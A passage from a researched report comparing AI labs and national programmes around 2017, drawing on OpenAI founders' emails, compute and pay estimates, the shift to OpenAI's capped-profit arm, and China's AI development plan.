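| Researchers | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Researchers who submit papers | 200 | 40 | 4 |
| Accepted papers | **40** | 6 | 2 |
| Accepted papers per researcher | 0.04 | **0.12** | 0.04 |
| Accepted papers per person submitting | 0.20 | 0.15 | **0.50** |

A has the most papers, B has the most per researcher, and C comes first by Brockman's ratio, which leaves out the 46 of C's 50 researchers who submit nothing. The ratio would be the same whether those 46 were building something more important than a paper or achieving very little. Brockman's measure therefore favoured organisations that discouraged publishing, but it was no worse than Karpathy's, which favoured big ones.

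Counting citations gives a laboratory more credit for papers that other researchers use, but a new paper has had no time to collect any, and the data had gaps. Talking Machines' *Citation Statistics of Machine Learning Papers* describes an attempt to gather citations for NIPS and ICML papers through their authors' Google Scholar profiles. Some authors had no profile, and some papers had changed their titles. The profiles also listed each author's current employer, so a laboratory could gain credit for old work by hiring the person who did it.

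That would have mattered a good deal because people in the field changed jobs so often. In the same reply to Musk, Brockman listed eight research breakthroughs from the previous five years. Graduate students had produced three of them, and by 2018 one of those students worked at Google and the other two at OpenAI. A fourth, in machine translation, was Ilya Sutskever's work at Google before he co-founded OpenAI. OpenAI could claim none of the eight if the credit went to the institution, or three if it followed the person.

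Paper counts also made companies look like a small part of the field. NIPS reported that 12% of authors in a sample of its submissions came from industry and 88% from academia. But Greydanus found that five of the seven invited speakers and ten of the 19 symposium organisers had industry affiliations, and concluded that company-funded researchers were setting the direction. Companies also had commercial reasons to be visible at these events, which were good places to recruit. Google (2017) announced that it was a top-level sponsor of ICML that year and was sending more than 130 employees, and called itself "a leader in ML research".

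### Computing power

Companies rarely said how many chips they had, so outsiders had to guess. Sutskever emailed one set of guesses to Musk and Brockman on 12 July 2017. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a blog post answering Musk's lawsuit. The first three rows below are Sutskever's estimates of what other laboratories had, and the last is OpenAI's own total.

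| Laboratory | GPUs | Multiple of OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | about 100,000 | 167 |
| Facebook AI Research (FAIR) | 15,000–20,000 | 25–33 |
| DeepMind, rented from Brain for AlphaGo | 5,000 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 600 | 1 |

Sutskever believed DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs for one project and allowed each researcher 50 for other research. OpenAI had about 11 GPUs for each of its 55 staff, so by his estimate the gap per person was less than five to one, far narrower than the gap between OpenAI and Brain in the table. He wanted OpenAI to buy enough GPUs to bring its own total to 5,000 as soon as possible.

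These are a rival's guesses, and Sutskever presented them as such ("we estimate", "apparently"). He had some basis for them because he had worked at Google, but he left before OpenAI launched in December 2015. He was also asking Musk for money to buy more chips, and a huge gap helped his case. His summary does not entirely match his figures. He wrote that Brain had "an order of magnitude or two" more GPUs than anyone, meaning ten to a hundred times as many, but by his estimates it had only five to seven times as many as FAIR.

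Google could have afforded 100,000 GPUs. Sutskever put the cost of OpenAI's 4,400 extra GPUs at at most $12m, or about $2,700 each. At that price, 100,000 would cost roughly $270m, and Karpathy put the 2016 profit of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at about $20bn. This makes the estimate plausible, but it doesn't show that Google bought them.

Even an accurate GPU count would have understated Google's computing power, because it left out the company's TPUs. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's training games. This does not confirm Sutskever's estimate that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs for AlphaGo, because the chips and the project were different.

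Owning chips was also different from being able to use them together, as Sutskever had explained to Musk a month earlier in an update dated 12 June. Large clusters had long let a company run many experiments at once, but they could not make one big experiment run much faster, so a university laboratory could keep up with Google. By 2017 researchers had learned to link hundreds of processors and run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. Sutskever thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

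If he was right, the size of the largest experiment a laboratory could run mattered far more than its total number of chips. Facebook's one-hour ImageNet training run, which Sutskever mentioned as an example of the new methods, used 256 GPUs, less than 2% of the number he thought FAIR had. His argument is also a reason to distrust paper counts, because a laboratory that runs many small experiments may well publish more papers than one that uses all its chips for a single large one.

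Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez came closer to measuring this in OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), which estimated the computing power used to train individual systems. They found that the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled every three to four months, which is eight- to 16-fold growth a year, so a ranking by computing power could quickly go out of date. Epoch AI, a research institute, later made the same kind of estimate for many more systems. But an estimate for a published system leaves out experiments that a company kept private and chips it had not yet used, and it doesn't show how many GPUs Google Brain had in July 2017.

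### Researchers, pay and budgets

Companies competed for staff because so few people could do the work. Element AI, a Montreal laboratory, estimated that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide had the skills for serious AI research, according to a New York Times article that Greydanus summarises. Uber had hired 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's AI programme in 2015, and four of the best-known AI academics at Stanford had resigned or taken leave. These figures show that researchers were moving into companies, but not which company had the best ones. Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had "the most talent dense team in the field", but didn't say how he had measured it.

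Pay was one possible measure, assuming that companies pay most for the people they think are best. In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk and Altman some examples of pay he had come across while recruiting.

| Employer | Annual pay in Brockman's examples |
|---|---|
| DeepMind | $250,000 in total, with perhaps $300,000 available after negotiation |
| OpenAI (standard new offer) | $175,000 salary and $125,000 bonus |
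| Apple | $550,000 in cash, presumably with shares as well |
| Google | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares |
| Facebook | $800,000, much of it in shares, for one person; a spoken offer of about $1.25m to another |

DeepMind, which had perhaps the strongest reputation of the five, offered the least. Apple offered the most cash of any company in the list, and Brockman described it as "a bit desperate" and doubted that anyone good was accepting. The examples are few and second-hand, and the people in them differed in experience. Still, the examples suggest that a high offer could mean a company was struggling to attract people in other ways. OpenAI asked some recruits to take a large pay cut for its mission, so it was more attractive to them than its salaries alone would indicate.

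Salaries also rose because rivals bid against each other. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to everyone on the team. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. The raises would have moved OpenAI up in a ranking by pay, even though its researchers were no better than the day before.

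Staffing the whole of DeepMind cost $138m in 2016, or $345,000 for each of its 400 employees, according to New York Times figures quoted by Greydanus. The average salary was lower, because staff costs normally include items such as employers' taxes and pensions. The average cost also depends on the headcount, which Business Insider put at about 250 in October 2016, though that figure covered only King's Cross.

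Karpathy gave Musk a higher figure, telling him that DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 were around $250m, excluding computing. Both numbers could be right, since operating expenses include more than staff. Karpathy also guessed that DeepMind might by then be spending about $500m a year. According to Hodson's figures for 2017, DeepMind lost £282m after billing other Alphabet companies £54m, so it must have spent roughly £336m, or about $430m at that year's average exchange rate. Karpathy's guess was a little high, but much more accurate than his claim about Google's share of research.

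DeepMind's spending is a better guide to how much Alphabet was willing to risk than to how much DeepMind was achieving. If Karpathy was right that the expenses excluded computing, they left out one of DeepMind's main advantages. Google Brain's budget is even harder to compare, because Brain was part of Google and did not report a separate loss.

### Acquisitions, investment and patents

Companies around the world completed about $21.3bn of AI-related mergers and acquisitions in 2017, up to early December. That was around 26 times the total for 2015, according to PitchBook data reported by The Economist. Some of the growth may have come from businesses starting to describe themselves as AI companies. The total also measures what buyers paid, not what they gained for AI research. Google had earlier bought DeepMind for $500m or $600m, equivalent to less than 3% of the 2017 total, but the purchase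 did more for its reputation in AI research than most larger deals could have.

Other estimates of the money going into AI were too inconsistent to rank companies by. BNN reported an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that technology giants invested as much as $30bn in AI research and acquisitions in 2016, and that venture capital and private equity firms put another $9bn into AI start-ups. Scribani's *These US tech giants have the most AI-related patents* gives AI-related funding of $15.2bn in 2017, up 144%. That implies about $6.2bn in 2016, well below McKinsey's $9bn for start-ups alone. The estimates probably differ over what counts as an AI company or an investment in one, but both show that much more money was arriving.

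Ranking companies by patents gave yet another order, usually with IBM and Microsoft at the top. This was probably because both were much older companies, with large research divisions and long experience of filing patents. Their totals had built up over decades and included many inventions unrelated to deep learning. DeepMind and OpenAI were too young to have many patents, even if they had wanted them.

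A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but the deep learning laboratories published many of their best ideas. Karpathy told Musk that others could copy a published improvement in an algorithm almost immediately. He thought this helped Google most, because it had the computing power to use other people's ideas on a larger scale. If so, a company could benefit from a new method without inventing or patenting it. IBM's high position is hard to reconcile with what AI researchers thought of it in 2017, and is probably better evidence of how the company managed its inventions than of how close it was to AGI.

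### Whether anyone was working on the right thing

None of these measures showed whether a laboratory's research was leading towards general intelligence. A company with the most papers, chips and money could still have been working on methods that would never produce it.

How much computing power mattered depended on what people thought was holding AI back. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI researchers lacked key ideas, that top people produced those ideas, and that big computer clusters mattered less. In July 2017 he still thought several ideas were missing, including how a system could use what it had learned about one thing to learn another, but he now believed researchers would find them if they had enough hardware to run the right experiments in seven to ten days. Karpathy went further in January 2018, saying that computing power was necessary for AGI and possibly even sufficient.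 On that view a ranking by computing power came close to a ranking by progress towards AGI, but if the missing ideas were harder to find than Sutskever thought, it showed only who could search for them fastest.

Some researchers doubted that people in the field understood their results well enough to know who was ahead. Ali Rahimi called machine learning the new alchemy in an award acceptance speech at NIPS in December 2017. According to Greydanus, Rahimi thought researchers spent too much time raising scores on standard datasets and too little finding out why their methods worked. Yann LeCun published a strong criticism of the speech within hours. Rahimi's complaint also applies to the rankings, because a laboratory could publish many papers with slightly better scores without learning much about how to build a more general system.

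Conference reviewers' decisions depended partly on fashion and luck. At ICLR 2018, they accepted 85% of papers with the keyword "exploration" but only 12% of those with the keyword "classification", according to the blogger prlz77. The blogger also reports that *Progressive Growing of GANs*, an Nvidia paper on generating realistic images, received scores of 8, 8 and 1. The reviewer who gave it a 1 worried that the authors had not concealed their identities properly. The organisers still chose the paper for one of only 23 full talks. Brockman put it first in his list of breakthroughs, but it would have added only one to Nvidia's total in a count of papers.

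OpenAI and DeepMind had both invested heavily in self-play. Brockman told Musk that it gave OpenAI "a credible path" to better software, and cited AlphaGo and OpenAI's own program for the video game Dota 2 as proof that it worked. Neither laboratory's papers, chips or salaries could show whether self-play would work outside games. Google researchers presented the transformer in one of the 679 papers accepted at NIPS 2017. Brockman did not include it in the list of breakthroughs he wrote less than two months later.

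## What did OpenAI's founders believe about their chances?

OpenAI's founders thought from the start that Google was far ahead of them, and they disagreed about whether they could catch up. Elon Musk thought OpenAI's odds were good in December 2015, but by December 2018 he put its chance of mattering at zero. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman thought that anyone with enough hardware might build AGI in less than ten years. The founders' belief that Google was ahead was one reason OpenAI, a non-profit, took money from investors.

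### Where the emails come from

OpenAI released its selection of the founders' emails in March and December 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* arranges them in order alongside those from Musk's lawsuit and marks which came from OpenAI. OpenAI and Musk were each choosing evidence for a dispute. For example, OpenAI blacked out Brockman's list of possible board members in a January 2018 email. The compiled version includes his remark, next to one of the names, that Demis Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry body, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". OpenAI's December post leaves out a September 2017 note in which Shivon Zilis, the go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever. Much of the bargaining took place in meetings and phone calls, for which there is only a partial record.

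Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that its leaders had broken a commitment to keep it a non-profit. He wanted an end to the for-profit structure and $150bn in damages, to go to a charitable trust. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed the claims. The jurors answered only the questions about the deadline (verdict form reproduced by The Decoder, 2026), so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

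Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He could not appeal immediately because his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending, and a party normally has to wait for the whole case to finish. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) reports that, as of 10 August, Musk had asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he lost, but the judge had not entered one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. His company xAI did appeal to the Ninth Circuit in July, but in a different case, about trade secrets, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court has ruled on whose account of OpenAI's early years is right.

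### "Someone other than Google"

In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, Altman wrote that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, with some kind of non-profit holding the technology for the world. His argument works only if AI is inevitable and if who builds it first matters more than when. He did not ask in the email whether another competitor would make Google hurry.

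In November 2015, while OpenAI's founders were drafting their launch announcement, Musk told Brockman that announcing $100m in funding would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1bn, and offered to cover whatever other donors did not. On launch day he told the team they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", but said that they had right on their side and that he liked the odds.

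Two months later, on 19 February 2016, Musk wrote that the probability of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" increased every year and would likely pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. He did not define the term, but he evidently meant something like AGI. Researchers in the Grace survey that spring gave the entire field a 10% chance within nine years, though for a more demanding standard. Musk added that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", so he was not aiming purely for accuracy. DeepMind had not built AGI by early 2019, but that does not refute a forecast that may have been only slightly above 10%.

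Sutskever replied that, among other problems, AI researchers were "doing pretty badly with language right now". Musk was still worried. When Brockman asked him that weekend how much to offer recruits, he answered that OpenAI would get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it, without giving evidence, of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The Ethics Board that Hodson described might not have reassured him, because DeepMind's founders reportedly sat on it.

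### Sutskever's case for hardware

On 12 July 2017, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman an email headed "The business of building AGI". He wrote that people assume AI is hard because clever people have worked on it for so long without success. In his view, the previous five years had shown that neural networks, one of the field's earliest and simplest ideas, were right all along and had only needed faster computers.

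He then argued that hardware limits which breakthroughs are possible at any given time. He claimed that past breakthroughs had come from networks that took seven to ten days to train. He said researchers use a bigger network when an experiment takes less time than that, but cannot keep all the details in their heads and improve on it when it takes longer. He compared this to physics, where cleverness cannot make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

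Sutskever expected deep learning hardware to get ten times faster every year for four or five years, making it 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. In as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use so much computing power that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI, given the right algorithm". Finding the algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments in simulated worlds where AI agents competed with each other. On this timetable, AGI could arrive between 2023 and 2025. He had "reason to believe" that the hardware would cost less than $10bn, but did not explain how he got that figure.

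Sutskever was right that the leading developers would need far more computing power, but individual chips improved much more slowly than he expected. Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2022 was about eight times as fast at neural-network arithmetic as its 2017 counterpart. Developers got most of their extra computing power by buying more chips and running them for longer, and training a large language model began to take weeks or months. Companies have since spent many times $10bn on AI hardware, and researchers still disagree about whether any system counts as AGI. The most general systems learned mainly from text written by people, rather than from competing in simulations as he had predicted.

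He also made four forecasts for the three years to July 2020. One mentions the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who exchanges written messages with it cannot tell it from a person.

| Forecast for July 2020 | Situation in July 2020 | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" | Wrong. OpenAI's robot hand had solved a Rubik's cube in October 2019, but it failed four times in five on the hardest scrambles | Still not solved; OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021 |
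| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | Wrong for systems based on deep learning | AI systems began to settle open mathematical problems in the mid-2020s |
| AIs consistently win programming competitions | Wrong | DeepMind's AlphaCode did about as well as the middling human entrant in 2022; in 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the university world finals, one more than the best human team |
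| Convincing chatbots, but none that passes the Turing test | Roughly right. Google's Meena and OpenAI's GPT-3, both from 2020, could keep up a plausible conversation for a while | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 |

Only the chatbot forecast, the most cautious one, came true on time. Sutskever was right about the direction of progress on theorems and programming, but his forecasts were about five years too early.

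His shorter forecasts had the same fault. In June 2017 he expected to solve the one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2 in a month, and it took two. In July he said a physical robot would solve the Rubik's cube in September, and it took two years longer. He also promised to "completely solve" adversarial examples by the end of August. These are images altered slightly so that a neural network misreads them, and researchers have still not found a complete defence. Eight days later, he reported that OpenAI had released an adversarial example that could fool a camera from every angle. Sutskever probably believed much of what he forecast, since he had little to gain by promising Musk results that Musk could check within weeks. Some of the optimism may still have been salesmanship, because the July email also asked for a great deal of money.

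### Dota 2 and the "triggering event"

In Dota 2, two teams of five fight for control of a map, though people also play one against one. OpenAI chose the game as a test of self-play, and the work seemed to confirm what Sutskever believed about hardware. In June 2017 he reported that every experiment was using more than 1,000 processor cores, even though the networks were extremely small and played only the one-on-one game. The full game would need experiments at least ten times larger. OpenAI later said it learned from this project that it needed far more computing power than it had imagined.

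By 12 July the program had beaten OpenAI's best human tester, one of the top 30 one-on-one players in North America, but people could still exploit it by playing strangely. On 11 August, by OpenAI's account, it beat the world's best players at the one-on-one game. Musk wrote to the other founders that night: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event."

In January 2018, Brockman named this program and AlphaZero as the only two "major demonstrations of working systems" in the previous five years. The comparison was generous to OpenAI, because its program played a reduced version of one game, while AlphaZero had mastered three complete games. OpenAI's five-player system beat the world champions in April 2019, although the teams could choose from only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

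The "next step" was a for-profit company, which the founders had been discussing since July. Sutskever wanted exclusive access to the chips of Cerebras, a hardware start-up, because he thought they would put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors. On 13 July, Brockman and Musk discussed a merger with Cerebras and then OpenAI's structure. Brockman reported afterwards that Musk thought a non-profit had been right early on but might not be any longer, and said that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later, after Musk had forwarded news of China's AI plan, Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018, and later become a government project.

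### Who would control AGI

The founders agreed on having a company but disagreed about who should run it. On 28 August, Zilis summarised Brockman and Sutskever's position for Musk. They could accept him having nearly full control for two or three years if he put in the time, but they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that nobody would have absolute control of AGI if the company created it. They also wanted to raise much more than $100m, because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much. Musk replied within minutes that this was "very annoying" and asked Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

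Negotiations continued anyway. Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares, according to a message between Zilis and Brockman, and he wanted to be chief executive. In an email of 13 September, he proposed that he and his fellow investors have the right to appoint four directors, and that Brockman, Sutskever and Altman have three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". Under his plan, the board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 people. At 16, he would have a quarter of the influence, the least he was comfortable with. Two days later, his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose.

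OpenAI describes these terms as a demand for absolute control, while Musk's email describes control that he would soon give up. The dispute was about whether he would give it up. On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that they feared Musk would choose to keep control as the company made real progress towards AGI, despite his current intentions. Musk had told them their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because a company on the verge of AGI would be much more important than any individual and could carry on without them.

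They reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Hassabis could create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the chief executive title mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had influenced their decisions, and that they had neglected the question of control as a result.

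Musk replied nine minutes later that he had "had enough" and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit, and within two days Brockman and Sutskever had agreed to continue with it. OpenAI therefore remained a non-profit, which its leaders had just decided could not raise enough money to compete. Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, but Altman was confident only of tens of millions.

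### "Certain failure"

In January 2018 the founders considered raising money through an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers were concerned about it, and Musk refused to support it because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. On 31 January he forwarded Karpathy's chart of conference papers, with the warning of "certain failure", and added that without immediate and dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". The only solutions he could think of were a major expansion of OpenAI, of AI research at Tesla, or of both.

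Brockman replied that evening. He agreed that OpenAI had to change course, but he thought the best future would come from expanding OpenAI. He and Sutskever had convinced "reputable people" that AGI could happen within ten years. He wrote that OpenAI had to build its own AI chips, a massive data centre and the best software team in the next three years. He wanted to go from about 40 staff at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. Six months earlier, Sutskever had planned for 200 by January 2020.

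Brockman also thought OpenAI's greatest advantage was "the moral high ground". He believed that to keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit and put more effort into safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he wrote, adding that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. He believed it was on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years, which was at least as optimistic as anything in Sutskever's July email. He had also found "appetite" for donations but "very large appetite" for investments, which made OpenAI's future as a non-profit look doubtful.

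An hour later, Karpathy sent Musk a longer argument for why OpenAI could not continue as it was:

1. Progress in AI comes mainly from computing power, data and infrastructure. The core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s.
2. Published improvements are easy to copy, but they achieve little without enough computers to use them at scale.
3. Google could pay for that scale, while OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not raise enough to compete seriously.
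4. By publishing its research, OpenAI might therefore be making things worse, because it was giving Google ideas for free.

The third step was the weak one, because it assumed that OpenAI would stay poor. If published ideas are easy to copy, any laboratory that finds the money can also copy Google's. OpenAI later built its language models on the transformer, which Google had published seven months before Karpathy wrote. OpenAI could also make its own ideas harder to copy by publishing less. Sutskever had told Musk in January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered, "Yup".

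Karpathy considered how OpenAI might get the money. Developing a product would distract from research, investors might push the company in the wrong directions, and he thought Apple and Amazon would be unsuitable partners. He thought the most promising option was for OpenAI to attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla finish a self-driving car in about two or three years, and the sales would pay for AI research. Karpathy worked for Musk at Tesla, so his recommendation suited them both. It also depended on another optimistic forecast, as Tesla had no fully self-driving car to sell by early 2021.

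Musk forwarded Karpathy's argument to Brockman and Sutskever on 1 February, writing that Karpathy was "exactly right". He said the chance of being a counterweight to Google was small even with Tesla, but "It just isn't zero." According to OpenAI, its staff did not want to work at Tesla. Musk left the board later that month.

He gave his lowest estimate on 26 December 2018. Without "a dramatic change in execution and resources", he put the probability of OpenAI being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google at 0%, "Not 1%". He thought several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately. OpenAI's resources did change dramatically within a year, so its later success does not show that he was wrong about the organisation as it stood.

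### How the for-profit arm began

Altman worked on an alternative to Tesla funding for most of 2018. In March, less than two months after Karpathy wrote that he could see no other source of money on Google's scale, Zilis told Musk that four or five large companies were interested in investing in OpenAI. Altman was considering capping their returns at 50 times what they put in, and they seemed willing to accept this in return for access to the technology. By December he was also arranging to move OpenAI's computing from Google, which OpenAI had been founded to beat, to Microsoft.

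OpenAI announced the new company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. According to a draft of the announcement, OpenAI had been unable as a non-profit to raise the many billions it expected to need, and had feared that becoming an ordinary company would mean giving up its mission. In the new "capped-profit" structure, the first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above that belonged to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake. This structure addressed some of the worries of September 2017 by bringing in investors without giving any of them control.

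If Sutskever was right about what AGI required, OpenAI would have needed expensive hardware even without rivals. Competition made the need urgent. He wanted the best results in the field every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage", and donations could not grow fast enough to pay for either. The founders also had other motives for creating a for-profit, including the financial returns that Brockman and Sutskever admitted had swayed them. When OpenAI published the founders' emails, it had a legal interest in presenting the change as unavoidable. But Musk, Brockman and Karpathy had all concluded before any lawsuit that OpenAI could not keep up with Google on its existing funding. They disagreed mainly about whose company should provide the rest.

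## How did China and other national programmes compare?

The United States led in AI in 2017 and China came second, though analysts disagreed about the size of the gap. China's government had the most ambitious plan of any country, aiming to make China the world's main centre for AI by 2030. The plan covered industry, research and public services and had little to do with AGI. China's largest technology companies had begun investing in AI well before officials wrote the plan. In late 2026 the best Chinese models still trail the best American ones, by four to nine months on most estimates.

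### What China's plan set out to do

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017), an English version, was published 12 days later. The plan has three stages, each with an aim for the technology and targets for the size of the industry. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the targets in dollars.

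| By | Aim for the technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | over RMB 150bn ($22.5bn) | over RMB 1tn ($151bn) |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | over RMB 400bn ($60bn) | over RMB 5tn ($754bn) |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the main centre of AI innovation | over RMB 1tn ($151bn) | over RMB 10tn ($1.5tn) |

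These are targets for gross output, which includes sales between businesses as well as sales to final customers. The core industry covered general-purpose technology such as deep learning software and chips. Related industries included smart vehicles and robots, but Ding found the line between the two categories unclear. A market research firm expected the core industry to produce about RMB 15bn in 2017, so the first target required tenfold growth in three years. Officials could meet part of the target by counting more companies as AI companies.

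The State Council wanted AI in factories, hospitals, farms, courts and the armed forces, and expected it to help maintain social stability. The council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers.

Safety was a small part of the plan. Officials wanted to have the first AI laws and some ability to assess and control the risks by 2025, but Ding found no further specifics. He also found little contact between Chinese researchers and Western groups working on safety. Of the more than 150 people who attended the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI, only Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, worked for a Chinese institution.

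The plan was partly a response to DeepMind. Two professors who advised on it called AlphaGo's mastery of Go a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. In April 2016, a month after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on what the match meant for command and decision-making. Some analysts noticed that the plan resembled three reports on AI from the Obama White House. Ding thinks American policy may have served as a template, but cautions that this reading may assume Chinese officials see events as Americans would.

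### Who was to carry it out, and with what money

The State Council gave the main responsibility to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was to house a new implementation office. A high-level party and government group would coordinate the work, and a committee of experts would advise. An earlier AI plan had shared authority among four agencies, including this ministry, but the new plan did not mention the other three. In December 2017 the industry ministry issued its own three-year action plan (available in English from Triolo and Kania, *Translation*). By the time the implementation office opened, 15 government bodies had a part in the work. Ding therefore describes China's effort as ministries, cities, companies and laboratories pursuing their own interests under broad guidance from the centre, and rejects the idea of a single programme run from Beijing.

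In November 2017 the science ministry chose four companies, soon known as the "national team", to lead work in particular areas:

- Baidu on self-driving cars
- Alibaba on smart cities
- Tencent on computer vision for medical diagnosis
- iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company, on voice

Ding thought the endorsements might help Baidu work with car manufacturers and help Tencent obtain hospital data, but might also reduce competition in those markets.

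The plan's funding section gives no total. The State Council wanted public money to support basic research, shared technology and demonstration projects, and expected companies and investors to supply much of the rest. The plan's main effect was to show local officials, universities and investors what the central government favoured. Some had already acted; Tianjin, for example, announced a $5bn AI fund a month before the plan came out.

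Such announcements are a poor guide to actual spending. Local governments and state-owned companies invested through "guidance funds", which aimed to raise RMB 3.3tn ($500bn) in 2016. Ding reports that the funds had put a little over $1bn into Chinese start-ups, and that none of the 911 had yet sold an investment successfully.

China could not quickly fix its shortage of chips with money. It had 4% of the world semiconductor production market in 2015, and none of its ten leading chip companies specialised in GPUs. In October 2017 the science ministry announced a project to build a chip with 20 times the performance and energy efficiency of Nvidia's M40 by 2021. The M40 dated from 2015, and Nvidia had already replaced it with faster chips.

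### Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent

*From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI "well before the government set targets". Baidu had the strongest reputation for research. Ng worked there for three years after helping to start Google Brain, and Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory built Deep Speech 2, which learned to transcribe English and Mandarin. By 2017 the company had two laboratories in Silicon Valley and was designing its own AI chips. Ding counted 79 takeovers of AI companies between 2012 and July 2017. American companies made 66 of them, and Baidu, the only Chinese buyer, made three.

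Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, had one laboratory in China and another in Seattle. Its Go program, Fine Art, won an international computer tournament in March 2017, a year after AlphaGo beat Lee. In October 2017 Alibaba announced that it would spend $15bn on research over three years. That averaged $5bn a year, more than ten times DeepMind's annual spending, but it also covered fields such as quantum computing.

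Ding judged that Chinese researchers could quickly reproduce the most advanced algorithms from anywhere in the world. But he thought that both companies and universities mostly applied existing methods and seldom attempted fundamentally new ones, a description that fits Fine Art.

### The United States and other governments

The American government relied on private companies and had no plan like China's. The Obama administration published three reports on AI in late 2016, one of which put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1bn for 2015. The Trump administration did not issue an AI strategy until February 2019.

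The Defense Department was more active. In 2014 it announced the "Third Offset", a strategy for keeping the US military lead through new technology, and Ding reports that the Chinese military responded by investing more in AI. In April 2017 the department started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. The US government was beginning to restrict China's access to chips. It had stopped Intel from selling China its powerful Xeon processors, and in September 2017 the White House blocked a state-backed Chinese fund from buying an American chip company.

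In a book published in November 2017, researchers from Tencent and a Chinese government institute called the United States "undoubtedly the forerunner" in AI research. They wrote that China should go from following to leading.

In March 2017 Canada announced a national strategy that included C$125m for research centres in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. The sum was small, but Canadian universities had supported several pioneers of deep learning, including Geoffrey Hinton, when few others were interested in the field. Britain had DeepMind, although Google owned it. A review commissioned by the British government recommended in October 2017 that the country train more AI specialists and make data easier to share.

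The European Union's Human Brain Project was closer to AGI in its aims than any of these. It began in 2013 as a ten-year effort, but in 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists protested about its goals and management. It then moved towards building research tools, and ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain.

Russia was a minor competitor in 2017, though its president made the year's most quoted remark about AI. On 1 September Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it knew. Three days later Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. Russia had no national AI strategy until 2019, and no Russian company appeared in Jang's ranking.

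### How Ding scored China and the United States

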